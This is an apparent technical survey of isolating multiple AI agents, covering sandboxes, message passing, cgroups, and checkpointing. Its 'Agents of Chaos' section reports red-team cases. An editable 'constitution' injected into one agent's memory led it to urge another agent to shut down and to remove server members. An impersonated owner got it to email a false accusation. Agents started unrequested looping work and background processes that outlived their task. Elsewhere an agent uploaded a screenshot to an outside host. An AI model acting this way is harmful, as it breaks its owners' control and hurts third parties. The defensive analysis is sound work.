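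The developer names two needs that processes don't meet. One is to give each agent the information relevant to its job. An operating system can block access to a file, but it can't determine which files matter for a job. An agent looking for a bug needs logs and failing tests, while one planning the work needs deadlines and the names of the people responsible, even if both are allowed to read everything.

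The other is the ability to undo actions without forgetting them. Suppose an agent edits six files, finds that its fix doesn't work and wants to go back. Restoring a snapshot of the whole machine undoes the edits but also erases what the agent learned from the failure. Keeping the process preserves that knowledge but leaves the edits in place. Version control can restore the files separately, but it can't recall an email or stop a program that the agent has started. Quine has no solution to either problem yet. Its connections also work only within one machine.

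### Messages and shared memory as duals

Developers have argued about messages and shared memory since long before there were AI agents. Lauer and Needham (1978), in *On the Duality of Operating System Structures*, tried to end the argument by showing that each design is a mirror image of the other. They described an idealised version of both and matched their parts one by one. Applied to the purchasing agents' budget, the match looks like this:

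| Messages | Shared memory |
|---|---|
| a process owns the budget | a module holds the budget behind a lock |
| an agent sends "spend 60" and waits for the reply | an agent calls the procedure `spend(60)` and waits for it to return |
| an agent sends a request and collects the reply later | an agent starts the procedure in parallel and collects the result later |
| requests queue for the owner | callers queue for the lock |
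| the owner leaves some kinds of request in the queue for now | a caller waits inside the module until a condition holds |

In both columns, only one request at a time can change the budget. A programmer can convert one version into the other by replacing each construct with its counterpart, without changing the check, the subtraction or the data.

Lauer and Needham then argued that the two versions also run equally fast. They divided the running time into three parts. The programs' own code takes the same time, because the conversion doesn't alter it. The time spent in queues is the same if both systems serve their queues in the same order. The rest is the time taken by basic operations, such as sending a message or entering a locked module. They asserted "without proof" that engineers can make these operations as efficient in either system as in the other, and cited one machine of each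 kind on which they were fast.

Lauer and Needham's main practical example was the CAP computer at Cambridge. One of its processes managed the system's internal file names and took requests as messages. Messages turned out to be rather slow on that machine, so the developers moved the same program into every process as a protected procedure, and hardly had to change its text. This supports the claim that the logic stays the same whether a program uses messages or procedure calls, though one style can be slower on a particular machine. Lauer and Needham concluded that the choice should depend on the hardware and programming environment, not on the application.

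They compare their models to the frictionless surfaces of physics textbooks and acknowledge that the conversion works only for programs written in a strict style. The result also implies a risk for agents, because an owner that stopped after each request to let an agent think would delay all the other agents as long as a lock would.

The duality compares programs that follow the rules, so it doesn't settle which design is safer between parties that distrust each other. In the message-based model, a process sends large data by passing a pointer to it and, by convention, then leaves the data alone. A hostile sender could keep the pointer and change the amount in a payment order after the receiver had checked it. In the shared-memory model, a hostile program with access to the budget's memory could skip the procedure and write to the budget directly. Whether either attack works depends on what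 the hardware or the compiler enforces. CAP's hardware protected its procedures, so its version without messages was not necessarily less safe.

### Handing data over without copying it

The usual way to enforce the convention is to copy the data, so that the sender can't change the receiver's version. Copying takes longer for larger messages. Microsoft's research system Singularity, begun in 2003, avoided both copying and sharing by allowing only one process at a time to own each piece of data.

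*Language Support for Fast and Reliable Message-based Communication in Singularity OS* (Fähndrich, Aiken and colleagues, 2006) describes how processes can exchange messages without moving the data. Each process has private memory, and data for messages goes into a separate area called the exchange heap, where every block is labelled with the number of the process that owns it. To send a block, the system changes the label and passes the receiver a pointer. The sender may still have its old pointer, but the compiler rejects any program that uses a block after giving it away. For example, a program that hands over a list and then tries to reverse it fails to compile, with an error about access to a "dangling reference". Lauer and Needham had listed almost the same rule as good practice.

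In the Singularity operating system, sending a block took about 1,200 processor cycles whether it held 1 byte or 64 kilobytes. On Linux and Windows, the time began to rise at around 1 kilobyte. Hunt and Larus report in *Singularity* that a message and its reply took 1,040 cycles, compared with 5,800 on Linux and 6,340 on Windows. On their 1.8 GHz processor, this saves less than three microseconds compared with Linux, which hardly matters to an agent whose model takes seconds to respond. A sending time that doesn't grow with size could matter when agents pass large files, images or recordings.

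Singularity also checked the order of messages. Developers wrote a contract for each connection that listed the permitted messages and the order in which they could be sent. Once the contract checker was ready, it found within seconds that the web server did not handle a message reporting that no data had arrived. According to Hunt and Larus, the bug had been there for almost a year.

These guarantees came with restrictions. Programs had to be in a form the system could verify, and a process couldn't load or generate new code while running. A coding agent that writes scripts and installs packages would have to start a new process for each piece of code, and most existing software wouldn't pass the check. Processes also couldn't share even read-only data, which would be awkward for ten agents that need the same manual. Ownership doesn't extend to a model's context, which keeps the text of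 a file after the agent has given the file away.

### Faults that remain

Programs that communicate only by messages can't corrupt each other's memory, but they can still get stuck or act on wrong information. *A Study of Concurrency Bugs and Advanced Development Support for Actor-based Programs* (Torres Lopez, Marr and colleagues, 2017) collects such faults from programs built on the actor model, in which every component keeps its state private.

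In a **deadlock**, one process waits for a message that another never sends. For example, a programmer agent might wait for a tester agent's requirements while the tester waits for the programmer's first draft.

The classic dining philosophers puzzle shows how this happens with shared resources. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the left fork at once, they all wait for the right one. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the philosophers' seats to five copies of the same model, which acted simultaneously. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 90% of runs ended in deadlock or ran out of time, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2, the best of the five models tested. Agents that moved at random failed in only 13% of runs, although with 20 to 30 runs each, the gap between them and GPT-5.2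 could be chance. The deadlocks happen because copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment.

One round of messages between agents before each move left Gemini's failure rate at 87%, while three rounds reduced it to zero in 20 runs. A prompt rule telling even-numbered agents to start with the right fork and odd-numbered agents to start with the left also reduced it to zero, without any messages.

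Newer models still deadlocked in a second study, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026). The agents took turns in this study, so its rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in 17%, so a monitor that checked only for deadlocks would have rated it above GPT-5.4, but none of its philosophers ate anything in 30 runs.

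Another solution is a process that owns all the forks and hands them out in pairs. Torres Lopez and colleagues give an example in which a small arithmetic error stops this process from putting every fork back. Two philosophers never eat and two eat only once, yet every process still answers its messages. With agents, such a fault could be hard to notice and also expensive, because each refused agent might keep calling its model to try again.

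**Order of arrival.** In another of their examples, a client tells a server to store the value 1 and then asks for it twice. Some message systems don't guarantee order, so the instruction can arrive between the two questions, and the client gets two different answers. A pipe with a single writer prevents this, but when several agents send requests to the same owner, one agent's message can still arrive between two messages from another.

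Processes can make decisions based on stale copies of data. Suppose two clients ask a database process whether a key is free, and it replies yes to both before either has stored a value. Each client then sends its value, and the second overwrites the first, as in the budget table. Two coding agents could take on the same bug in this way.

Torres Lopez and colleagues suggest that after telling a client that a key is free, the database should wait for that client's value before it answers any other client. This works for clients that reply in microseconds, but an agent might work on the bug for twenty minutes while all the others wait. As with the budget, a single request such as "assign bug 17 to me if it is free" works better.

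## Three agents in separate sandboxes that talk through a chat server

Quine's agents run as ordinary processes under one user, so they share that user's files and make system calls directly to the host's kernel. In April 2026, two members of the gVisor team described a setup with stronger isolation in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026). They ran three open-source agents on one rented server, each in its own gVisor sandbox, and had them exchange messages in a chat room.

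Perot and Chen hosted the chat room on their own server using Matrix, an open messaging standard. Each agent logged in with its own account, and a person could join the room through a web page.

| Agent | Model | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Gemma 4 | web browser, web search |
| PicoClaw, a minimal agent | GLM-4.7 Flash | shell commands, web access, GitHub |
| Hermes Agent | Qwen 3.5 | code execution, web browser, web crawler, speech |

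All three models run on one copy of Ollama, a program that serves models to other programs. Ollama and the chat server each have their own sandbox, as do Hermes Agent's browser, its code execution and each of the five services in its web crawler.

Perot and Chen asked the three agents in the room to fetch gVisor's home page and check that they were running in gVisor, and all three did. This shows that the agents work in such sandboxes, but Perot and Chen report no joint task and no attack. They call the set-up "contrived" and say it makes no practical sense. To keep the instructions short, they turned off authentication in OpenClaw and let it join any chat room it was invited to. They warn readers not to use these settings in a real deployment.

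### A second kernel that runs as a program

The second kernel in gVisor is a program called the Sentry, and each sandbox has its own. In an example from gVisor's developers, a program requests its process number, and the Sentry returns it from its own table of the sandbox's processes, without any request to the host's kernel. An administrator who lists the host's processes won't see the sandboxed ones.

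Other requests need something from the host, such as the contents of a file. A helper process called the Gofer manages the sandbox's files and gives the Sentry access to the ones the operator has allowed. The Sentry can make only a small set of requests to the host's kernel, and it creates these itself instead of forwarding the program's requests. If an attacker took over the Sentry, a system-call filter would still block most of what the attacker could try on the host.

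The Sentry therefore has to reproduce Linux in new code, and a program can't use any feature that gVisor's developers haven't rewritten. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, measured how much this matters for coding work by running 74,379 test cases both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. Their employer, the Chinese technology company Tencent, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. At first, 85.18% of the test cases passed in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After some repairs, gVisor reached 86.91%. They also found that a terminal program kept a processor core 96.6% busy in gVisor but almost idle in an ordinary container, because gVisor handled one system call slightly differently from Linux.

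Perot and Chen claim, without giving measurements, that gVisor sandboxes start and stop in milliseconds and that a host can run more of them at once than virtual machines. The second claim follows from the design, since a gVisor sandbox takes memory from the host and returns it as its needs change, while a virtual machine reserves it. In November 2026, gVisor's developers reported times for a related operation, restoring a saved sandbox with 2 GiB of memory, which took 939 milliseconds from a slow disk and 71 milliseconds when the host already had the saved files in memory.

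In the demonstration, graphics memory was a tighter constraint than the sandboxes, because the three models took up 173 GB of it.

### What the three agents still share

Every agent's context passes through Ollama, the model server, so anyone who gained control of it could read every context and change the replies. A shared model server can also leak information without a break-in, because of the methods many servers use to reduce computation.

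To process a context, a model computes intermediate values for each token. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the same opening text always produces the same values, so servers store and reuse them for the next request that begins the same way. If ten agents start from the same 5,000 tokens of instructions, the server has to process them only once. But servers typically look up the stored values by the text alone, regardless of who sent it. A request with a stored opening gets a faster answer, so response times can reveal that someone else has recently sent the same text.

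Giving each user a separate cache closes this leak, but users then lose the savings from text they have in common. *Mirage* (2026) proposes keeping the cache shared and disguising the response times when requests look like an attempt to probe it. In Perot and Chen's demonstration, each agent uses a different model, and these models can't use each other's stored values, so the leak should not arise between the three agents. It could arise between agents that use the same model.

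Agents can also delay each other at the model server. If one sends a series of very long contexts, the others may have to wait for their replies. A limit on that agent's sandbox wouldn't help, because the model runs in Ollama's sandbox. The operator would have to limit each agent's requests at the model server.

The chat server controls the agents' accounts, so anyone who breaks into it could post messages under any agent's name. OpenClaw's messages aren't encrypted end to end, so the server can also read them. The messages are free text, and unlike in IsolateGPT, no program checks their format. Anything one agent posts in the room can end up in the other two agents' contexts.

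All the sandboxes depend on one host, so if it fails, everything stops. gVisor leaves limits on memory and processor time to the host's cgroups. Perot and Chen's commands set no such limits for the three agents' own containers, so one runaway agent could slow down the others.

The graphics driver is an exception to gVisor's rule that the Sentry never forwards a request. According to gVisor's *GPU Support* page, gVisor passes supported requests for the graphics processor to the host's driver with only minimal changes. gVisor is therefore "much less effective" against flaws in that driver, and operators have to keep the driver up to date. In the demonstration, only Ollama's sandbox has access to the graphics processors, so an agent would first have to take control of Ollama to attack the driver directly. Perot and Chen allow every driver function that gVisor supports, although the documentation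 advises operators to add functions sparingly.

Boundaries of this kind have failed before, through flaws in kernels, virtual machine monitors and container software and through misconfiguration.

### Where the sandbox, the keys and the rules belong

For a more practical system, Perot and Chen suggest sandboxing individual tools first. Most tools only fetch something from the web and have no reason to read local files. Sandboxing a video converter, for example, prevents it from reaching other files on the computer that a malicious video refers to. Long-running helpers that use the network, such as a browser or the program that connects an agent to a messaging service, can also have their own sandboxes.

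They also recommend a sandbox around the agent's main program. An agent that repairs or updates itself needs almost complete control over its own code and settings. It can have that control inside a sandbox, where the operator can undo a destructive change by restoring a saved state. As with Quine, the agent then loses what it learned after that state was saved, unless its notes are stored elsewhere.

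The program that decides what the agent may do should stay outside this sandbox. Otherwise, an agent with control over its own settings could rewrite the rules that restrict it. Keys for outside services should also stay outside, so that every use of a key goes through a program the agent can't change. IronClaw works this way, much like *Tracekit Box*. In the demonstration, however, PicoClaw's GitHub key and chat server access token are in a settings file inside its own sandbox.

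Perot and Chen see little need to sandbox components that run only trusted code, such as a local database for the agent's memory. A sandbox around the database wouldn't stop an agent from storing false notes in it.

They describe gVisor as "necessary, but not sufficient", because the operator still has to decide what to sandbox and when, without help from gVisor. "Necessary" is too strong, since a virtual machine can do the same job, but an incident in their own demonstration supports "not sufficient". OpenClaw took a screenshot of a web page that its chat interface couldn't display, so it uploaded the picture to an outside image-hosting service and replied with the link. The picture showed gVisor's public website, so no harm was done. Uploading a picture of a private document would have leaked it, and gVisor would not have prevented the leak because the sandbox allowed the agent to use the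 internet.

### Six agents that met by chat and email

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues reported in *Agents of Chaos* how separately hosted agents behave when people and other agents can write to them. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each in its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6 and shared a second server. The agents also had email, could run any command on their own machines and could rewrite their own instructions.

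Every agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which an attack failed or the agents behaved better than expected. In the eleven cases, the agents caused harm through actions that their owners' settings allowed, such as sending email and deleting files. None of these cases was an escape from a virtual machine. The researchers looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often failures occur.

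**Loops.** The experiments with loops began with a false alarm. Two agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and shut one down, but it turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop, in four ways:

- A researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes.
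- The researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that same file. Ash started two background programs with no condition for stopping and reported that the set-up was complete.
- Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux treated its own earlier messages as those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. It ended the conversation after about six minutes.
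- The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The last exchange used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so it cost little. A limit on memory or processor time would probably not have caught it, but a cap on messages would have. The two agents also started work that nobody had requested and designed a procedure for coordinating with each other. Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

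The background programs may be the more practical problem. Someone other than the owner made the request that led to them, yet they ran on the owner's machine and kept running after the conversation ended. The virtual machine kept them away from other computers but did not stop them from running.

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents were to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash emailed Flux to try to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and when asked to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server.

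Ash then shared the link with Jarvis and explained what the document was for. Neither the chat nor the document contained an instruction to do this, although Shapira and colleagues mention in one passage that other agents had asked about the constitution. They argue that sharing the link extended the attacker's reach to a second agent. They don't report that Jarvis followed the rules or that Flux shut down, so the case shows how one agent can pass a harmful instruction to another, but not that the second agent acted on it.

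After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that someone was dangerous and asked it to spread the warning. Ash sent the false accusation to its entire mailing list. Ash had a private machine throughout, but it could still affect others through its email account and its rights on the Discord server.

The same channels also let one agent teach another a useful skill. Doug had learned to download research papers, and a researcher asked it to teach Mira. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked Mira's download. Mira reported what had gone wrong, Doug suggested another address, and the download worked.

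Another time, a researcher asked both agents to move a file. Mira agreed and Doug refused. When the two posted summaries of their day in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to explore their machines, and Mira said it would refuse such requests from that person in future. In a separate test, an agent refused to post a hostile message meant to spread to other agents.

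Agreement between agents can also be misleading. A researcher wrote to Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents checked the claim by asking the Discord account that was supposedly stolen, then rejected it, and each treated the other's view as confirmation. They were right, but a second agent adds little protection when it relies on the same evidence as the first.

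The agents involved in the loops and the spread of the constitution used Kimi K2.5, while those in the two cases of helpful advice used Claude Opus 4.6. The two groups were on different servers and faced different requests, so the study can't show whether the model made the difference. It also has no comparison group of agents that shared a machine. It does show that agents in separate virtual machines can still harm each other's owners when their messages and permissions are unrestricted.

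### Agents that answer only to a supervisor

*Build a multi-agent supervisor pattern on Red Hat AI* (Red Hat, July 2026) presents a design in which the agents don't write to each other. Its example is an online shop where payments have stopped working. Finding the cause requires performance figures, application logs and reports of past incidents. A single agent with access to all three would need several keys, and a hostile line in the logs could lead it to misuse any of them.

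Red Hat gives each source its own agent, with its own sandbox and network rules. A supervisor, which is Claude running in Anthropic's cloud, divides up the investigation. For each task, a small program on the shop's own computers does the following:

1. It creates a new sandbox and installs the software the agent needs.
2. It allows one program in the sandbox to reach the addresses required for the task.
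3. It runs the agent, which uses a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on the shop's own model server.
4. It sends the agent's printed output to the supervisor and deletes the sandbox.

Red Hat limits the damage from a stolen key by giving each agent access to only one source. Perot and Chen would keep the key out of the sandbox, and an operator could do both.

In a trial run, one agent reported that the database had almost run out of connections. Another found that a new version of the payment software had gone live two minutes before the failures began, and the third found a similar incident from March. Claude combined the three reports and recommended going back to the previous version. The data were simulated, but the sandboxes, network rules and models were real. Red Hat also confirmed that a sandbox blocked access to the model server until the program added a rule allowing it. Red Hat doesn't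 report a test with a hostile log entry.

This design would have prevented several of the failures in the study by Shapira and colleagues. Two agents can't keep each other talking if neither can write to the other. Background programs disappear with the sandbox, and a stranger can't send an agent instructions by chat or email. However, agents can't help each other directly the way Doug and Mira did. If the log agent finds something that the metrics agent should look into, the supervisor has to notice it and start a new task.

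Red Hat says an attack through the logs would affect only one agent's sandbox. The network rules should keep the log agent from reaching other systems directly, but its summary still goes into the supervisor's context. A hostile sentence in the summary could influence the supervisor's conclusion or the next task it gives another agent. IsolateGPT had the same weakness when one ride-hailing app's answer reached the model that compared fares. The other agents' network rules would still apply, so the attacker could use each agent only for what it is already allowed to do.

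The summaries are also meant to keep customers' data out of Anthropic's cloud, but the program forwards whatever the agent prints, so this depends on the agent leaving out personal details. Red Hat warns that tasks can leak data too, since asking an agent to search the logs for a named customer reveals the name to Anthropic. A fixed format could prevent leaks from the metrics agent, whose results are mostly numbers, but it would be less effective for descriptions of errors in the logs.

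The sandboxes rely on restrictions in the host's kernel and don't add a second kernel as gVisor does. All three agents use the same model on one server, which runs vLLM. *Governing the KV Cache* lists vLLM among the programs that reuse stored text, so response times could in principle reveal something about one agent's context to another. The network rules can't prevent this, since every agent needs access to the model server. Such a leak would matter less if all the agents worked for one company than if they worked for competitors.

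Creating a sandbox, installing software and setting rules for every task also takes time, though Red Hat gives no figures. It recommends a single sandbox for simple one-step jobs, and separate agents when one compromised agent could otherwise reach more than one system.

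## AgentCgroup: what limits on each agent's memory and processor time contain

Agents in separate sandboxes on one host still use the same memory and processors. If one agent starts a program that takes all the memory, the other agents' programs slow down or crash, even though no agent can read another's data. Linux can prevent this with cgroups, which count and limit the resources a group of processes uses. AgentCgroup is a research prototype that adapts cgroups to coding agents. These agents are hard to limit because their memory use can jump from a few hundred megabytes to several gigabytes and fall back within seconds.

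### How Linux limits a group of processes

An operator places an agent's processes in a cgroup and writes the limits into the group's control files. Programs that the agent starts later join the same group, so it can't escape a limit by starting more of them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes four limits that contain common faults:

| Limit | Control file | What the kernel does at the limit | Fault it contains |
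|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, hard | `memory.max` | tries to free memory, then kills a process in the group | memory leak |
| Memory, soft | `memory.high` | slows the group and takes back memory | memory leak or sudden burst |
| Processor time | `cpu.max` | makes the group wait for the next period | runaway loop |
| Number of processes | `pids.max` | refuses to start another process | endless spawning of processes |

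Suppose an agent runs a test program that leaks memory, taking 100 MB per second and never returning it. The program would fill a machine with 128 GB in about 21 minutes. The kernel would then kill a process to free memory, possibly one that belongs to another agent. If the agent's control group has a hard limit of 4 GB, the leak reaches that limit after 40 seconds. The kernel first tries to free some of the group's memory, for example by dropping file contents that it can read again from disk. If that isn't enough, it kills a process in that group, not in any other. The operator can also configure the kernel to kill the entire group, so that no half-working agent remains.

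The soft limit never causes a process to be killed, although memory use can exceed it in extreme conditions. The limit gives a monitoring program time to grant the agent more memory or end the job.

The limit on processor time consists of two numbers in microseconds. A setting of `50000 100000` allows the group 50 milliseconds of processor time in every 100, or half of one core. A program stuck in an endless loop keeps running under this limit, but it takes at most half a core from the other agents. An operator who doesn't want processors to sit idle can instead give each group a weight, which matters only when groups compete for processor time.

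A fork bomb, a program that endlessly starts copies of itself, is likely to use up the available process IDs before it reaches a memory limit. That is why there is a separate limit on the number of processes. This limit also counts threads, so it must leave room for programs such as browsers that use many of them.

Limits don't reserve resources, and operators can set limits that add up to more than the machine has. On a machine with 128 GB of memory, 64 agents with a limit of 4 GB each can exhaust the memory without any of them exceeding its limit. A separate setting, `memory.min`, stops the kernel from taking back memory that a group needs. It works only if the protected amounts together fit in the machine's memory. Otherwise, the kernel may constantly kill processes.

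The Linux kernel documentation also describes the memory count as "not completely water-tight". If two groups use the same memory, such as the cached contents of a shared file, the kernel charges it to one of them, and the operator can't tell in advance which one.

### What 144 coding tasks used

In *AgentCgroup* (February 2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues measured 144 runs of tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark of real software repairs, to find out what limits coding agents need. Each run used Claude Code as the harness and had its own container with no resource limits. Of these runs, 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's cloud service, and 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local graphics processor.

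Early in a run, memory use averaged about 185 MB, most of it for the harness. It rose when the agent ran tests or installed packages, typically to between 500 MB and 2 GB, and fell back after one or two seconds. The most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. Peak memory varied 20-fold across tasks, from 197 MB to about 4 GB.

The name of the tool is a poor guide to how much memory a call needs. Shell commands used an average peak of 4 GB in the medical imaging task but only 291 MB in a task on video streaming software. Running time also varies when a task is repeated. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

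Memory use can also build up during a run. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. These repeats left up to 502 MB of memory in use, so a limit that is high enough for the first test may be too low for later ones.

Processor use averaged only 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so memory determines how many of these agents fit on a machine.

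Zheng and colleagues attribute the bursts to tool calls. The evidence for this is stronger in the Haiku runs, where 98.5% of bursts above 300 MB occurred during a tool call, than in the GLM runs, where 67.3% did. They sampled only once per second, so they may have missed the true peaks of bursts that last one or two seconds. The measurements cover one harness and one kind of work.

### Reserving for the peak or limiting near the mean

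An operator with 128 GB of memory could reserve 4 GB for each agent, just under the highest peak. The machine could then hold 32 agents. If each used 264 MB on average, as in the medical imaging run, together they would use 8.4 GB and leave 93% of the memory idle. At Haiku's average processor use, they would keep about four of the test machine's 24 cores busy.

With a limit of 300 MB per agent, more than 400 agents would fit in memory. But the kernel would kill a process as soon as an agent ran a large test suite.

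The operator could also allow each agent 4 GB, run far more than 32 agents and rely on their bursts not coinciding. Zheng and colleagues found that demand is at its peak less than 2% of the time. Out of 100 agents like the one in the medical imaging run, about two would be at their peak at any moment, and all 100 would need roughly 31 GB in total. This fails when the agents do the same thing at the same time, such as when an operator starts 50 attempts at one task together. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with copies of the same job, and many ran out of memory without any control.

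In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, tight resource limits caused more tasks to end in infrastructure errors. The same Claude model attempted the tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, under six resource settings. In the strictest, each container had exactly the resources the benchmark recommends, and the system killed it if it used more. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of the tasks in that setting. The rate fell to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% without a limit.

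Tripling the limit made no measurable difference to the number of tasks solved, because most of the agents that hit the strict limit would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the success rate by 6 percentage points over the strictest setting, as agents could then install large packages and run heavy test suites. A limit therefore also affects which solutions an agent can try. In one task, some models started by installing a large set of data science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each container a set amount of resources and killing it only if it exceeds a higher limit, about three times that amount for this benchmark.

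### Why killing an agent costs more than killing a web service

When the kernel kills one copy of a web service, another can usually answer the next request because the service keeps its lasting data in a database outside the process. The agents that Zheng and colleagues measured instead ran their harness inside the container and kept their context in the harness's memory.

Killing such an agent discards its context, including everything it had read and worked out. A new container and harness then have to start, which took 31% to 48% of the total task time in the measurements. The new run may also fail where the old one would have succeeded, because a model rarely solves a task the same way twice.

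The old run may also have changed things that the new one has no record of. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a recovery system for agents in training, explains that repeating the old run's actions is unsafe because many actions have a further effect when repeated. For example, a script that adds a line to a file would add it twice.

### Limits per tool call, delays and explanations

AgentCgroup tries to avoid such kills, and to keep the damage small when one happens.

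Each agent has a cgroup, and each shell command it runs gets a temporary cgroup inside the agent's. A small program that stands in for the shell creates the temporary group, moves the command into it, records its peak memory and removes the group when the command ends. A test suite can then have a higher limit than a file search. If the kernel kills the test suite for exceeding its limit, the harness and the context survive. The harness needs no changes, but the method covers only tools that run through the shell, which accounted for 98.8% of tool time with GLM and 80.6% with Haiku.

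AgentCgroup also slows commands down before it resorts to killing them. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an operator load small programs into the running kernel. When a low-priority command exceeds its soft limit and memory is short, the eBPF program delays each further request for memory. If that doesn't help, AgentCgroup can freeze the command, which pauses it without ending it.

Zheng and colleagues do this inside the kernel because an ordinary monitoring program takes tens of milliseconds to notice a shortage and react. At the fastest growth rate they measured, about 3 GB per second, a program can take another 150 MB in 50 milliseconds. On a nearly full machine, reacting sooner can mean that a program is delayed rather than killed. An operator who keeps a few hundred megabytes free has less need for the faster reaction.

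Finally, AgentCgroup exchanges information with the agent. Before running a command, the agent can declare whether it expects to need a lot of memory or a little, and AgentCgroup sets the soft limit accordingly. If the kernel still kills the command, the agent receives a plain-language error message with the peak memory use and a suggestion to do less at once. Unlike an ordinary program, a model can act on this message, for example by running one test file instead of the whole suite. The models that ran out of memory while installing packages in Anthropic's experiment might have switched to the leaner solution if they had known the reason. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents estimate their needs well or change their approach after a message.

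### From three replayed runs to a crowded machine

Zheng and colleagues tested the delays with three recorded runs, one with high priority and two with low priority. Their peak memory use adds up to about 1,233 MB, but they had only 1,100 MB to share. With no control, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. With AgentCgroup, all three finished. It delayed the low-priority processes 239 times, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer.

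In a second test, with 1,300 MB, the high-priority process's 95th-percentile wait for memory fell by 29%, from 70.97 to 50.14 milliseconds. Only the slowest 5% of requests take longer than the 95th percentile.

Both tests replayed memory traces at 50 times their original speed with no model involved, whereas a real agent might give up on a slow command or try something else. Demand for memory exceeded supply by only 12%, so a short wait for one process to finish was enough. The prototype also needs kernel changes that the Linux developers had not yet accepted.

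Zhang and colleagues published a harder test in November 2026, as part of the evaluation of their own rival system, TenonAgent. They started about 72 recorded agent runs within ten seconds on a machine with 8 GB of memory and repeated any run that failed:

| Benchmark | AgentCgroup | Each agent's peak reserved | No control | TenonAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 120.6 min | 105.6 min | not stated | 21.3 min |
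| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 293.4 min | not stated | 43.4 min | 7.9 min |

On the data analysis tasks, AgentCgroup took almost seven times as long as running the agents with no control, even though the uncontrolled agents often crashed and had to restart. Running a fixed number of agents at a time, using the best number for the machine, took only about twice as long as TenonAgent. Zhang and colleagues have an interest in the comparison and ran AgentCgroup themselves, so its developers might have configured it better.

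Still, one plausible reason for a result in this direction is that a slowed or frozen program keeps the memory it already has. In a typical run that Zhang and colleagues recorded, the sandbox held about 150 MB while the agent waited for the model. If each sandbox held that much, 72 open sandboxes would need nearly 11 GB before any of them ran a test. Slowing the agents can't solve a shortage of that kind, because some of them have to release memory.

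TenonAgent frees memory by deleting an agent's sandbox while the agent waits for the model, then rebuilding it before the next command. This works because the harness, which keeps the conversation, runs outside the sandbox, and the files are in storage that outlasts it. TenonAgent deletes the sandbox only if nothing essential exists solely in a running program, such as a background server or an open shell. This condition held after 93.4% of the actions on SWE-bench and all of those on ScienceAgentBench. In runs with live models, the agents solved about as many tasks with TenonAgent as without it.

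The two groups also disagree about prediction. Zheng and colleagues argue that past use is a poor guide to what an agent will need. TenonAgent predicts how much memory each action will need from the text of the command and the course of the task so far. It identified 82.9% of the actions that needed more than 1 GB, while a predictor that used only the previous action's memory identified 48.8%. So past memory use alone is a poor guide, but the command contains useful information.

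### Saving an agent's state

An agent's context is text, so the harness can store a copy outside the agent's process. Zheng and colleagues write that the context "cannot be checkpointed or migrated", meaning that an operator can't save it and continue from the saved copy, on the same machine or another. This is true only of an agent that has no copy of its context outside the process that the kernel kills.

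Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company separated the parts of its agent hosting service. In the first version, the harness, the sandbox and the session record were in one container, and a container failure destroyed the session. Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container and stored the record separately from both. If a container fails now, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can request a new container. If the harness fails, another one reads the record and continues from the last event.

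The record restores the context, but not the files and running programs in the sandbox. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why an operator has to restore these together. Restoring only the files may leave a running program relying on contents that no longer exist, while restoring only the program leaves it with files that have changed since. DeltaBox saves both between actions and stores only what has changed. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds and causes no noticeable delay, because the agent is waiting for the model. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, but requires a frozen copy of the program in memory, which is in short supply. When that copy is gone, DeltaBox restores from a saved image in 9.29 milliseconds.

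*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) also covers changes outside the machine. It puts a program between the agent and a remote database, and this program saves the old values before the agent changes a row. To return to an earlier state, it undoes the changes in reverse order and then restores the files and running programs. It blocks any request it can't undo, and the prototype can undo only database commands, so an agent that has to send email would need a way around it.

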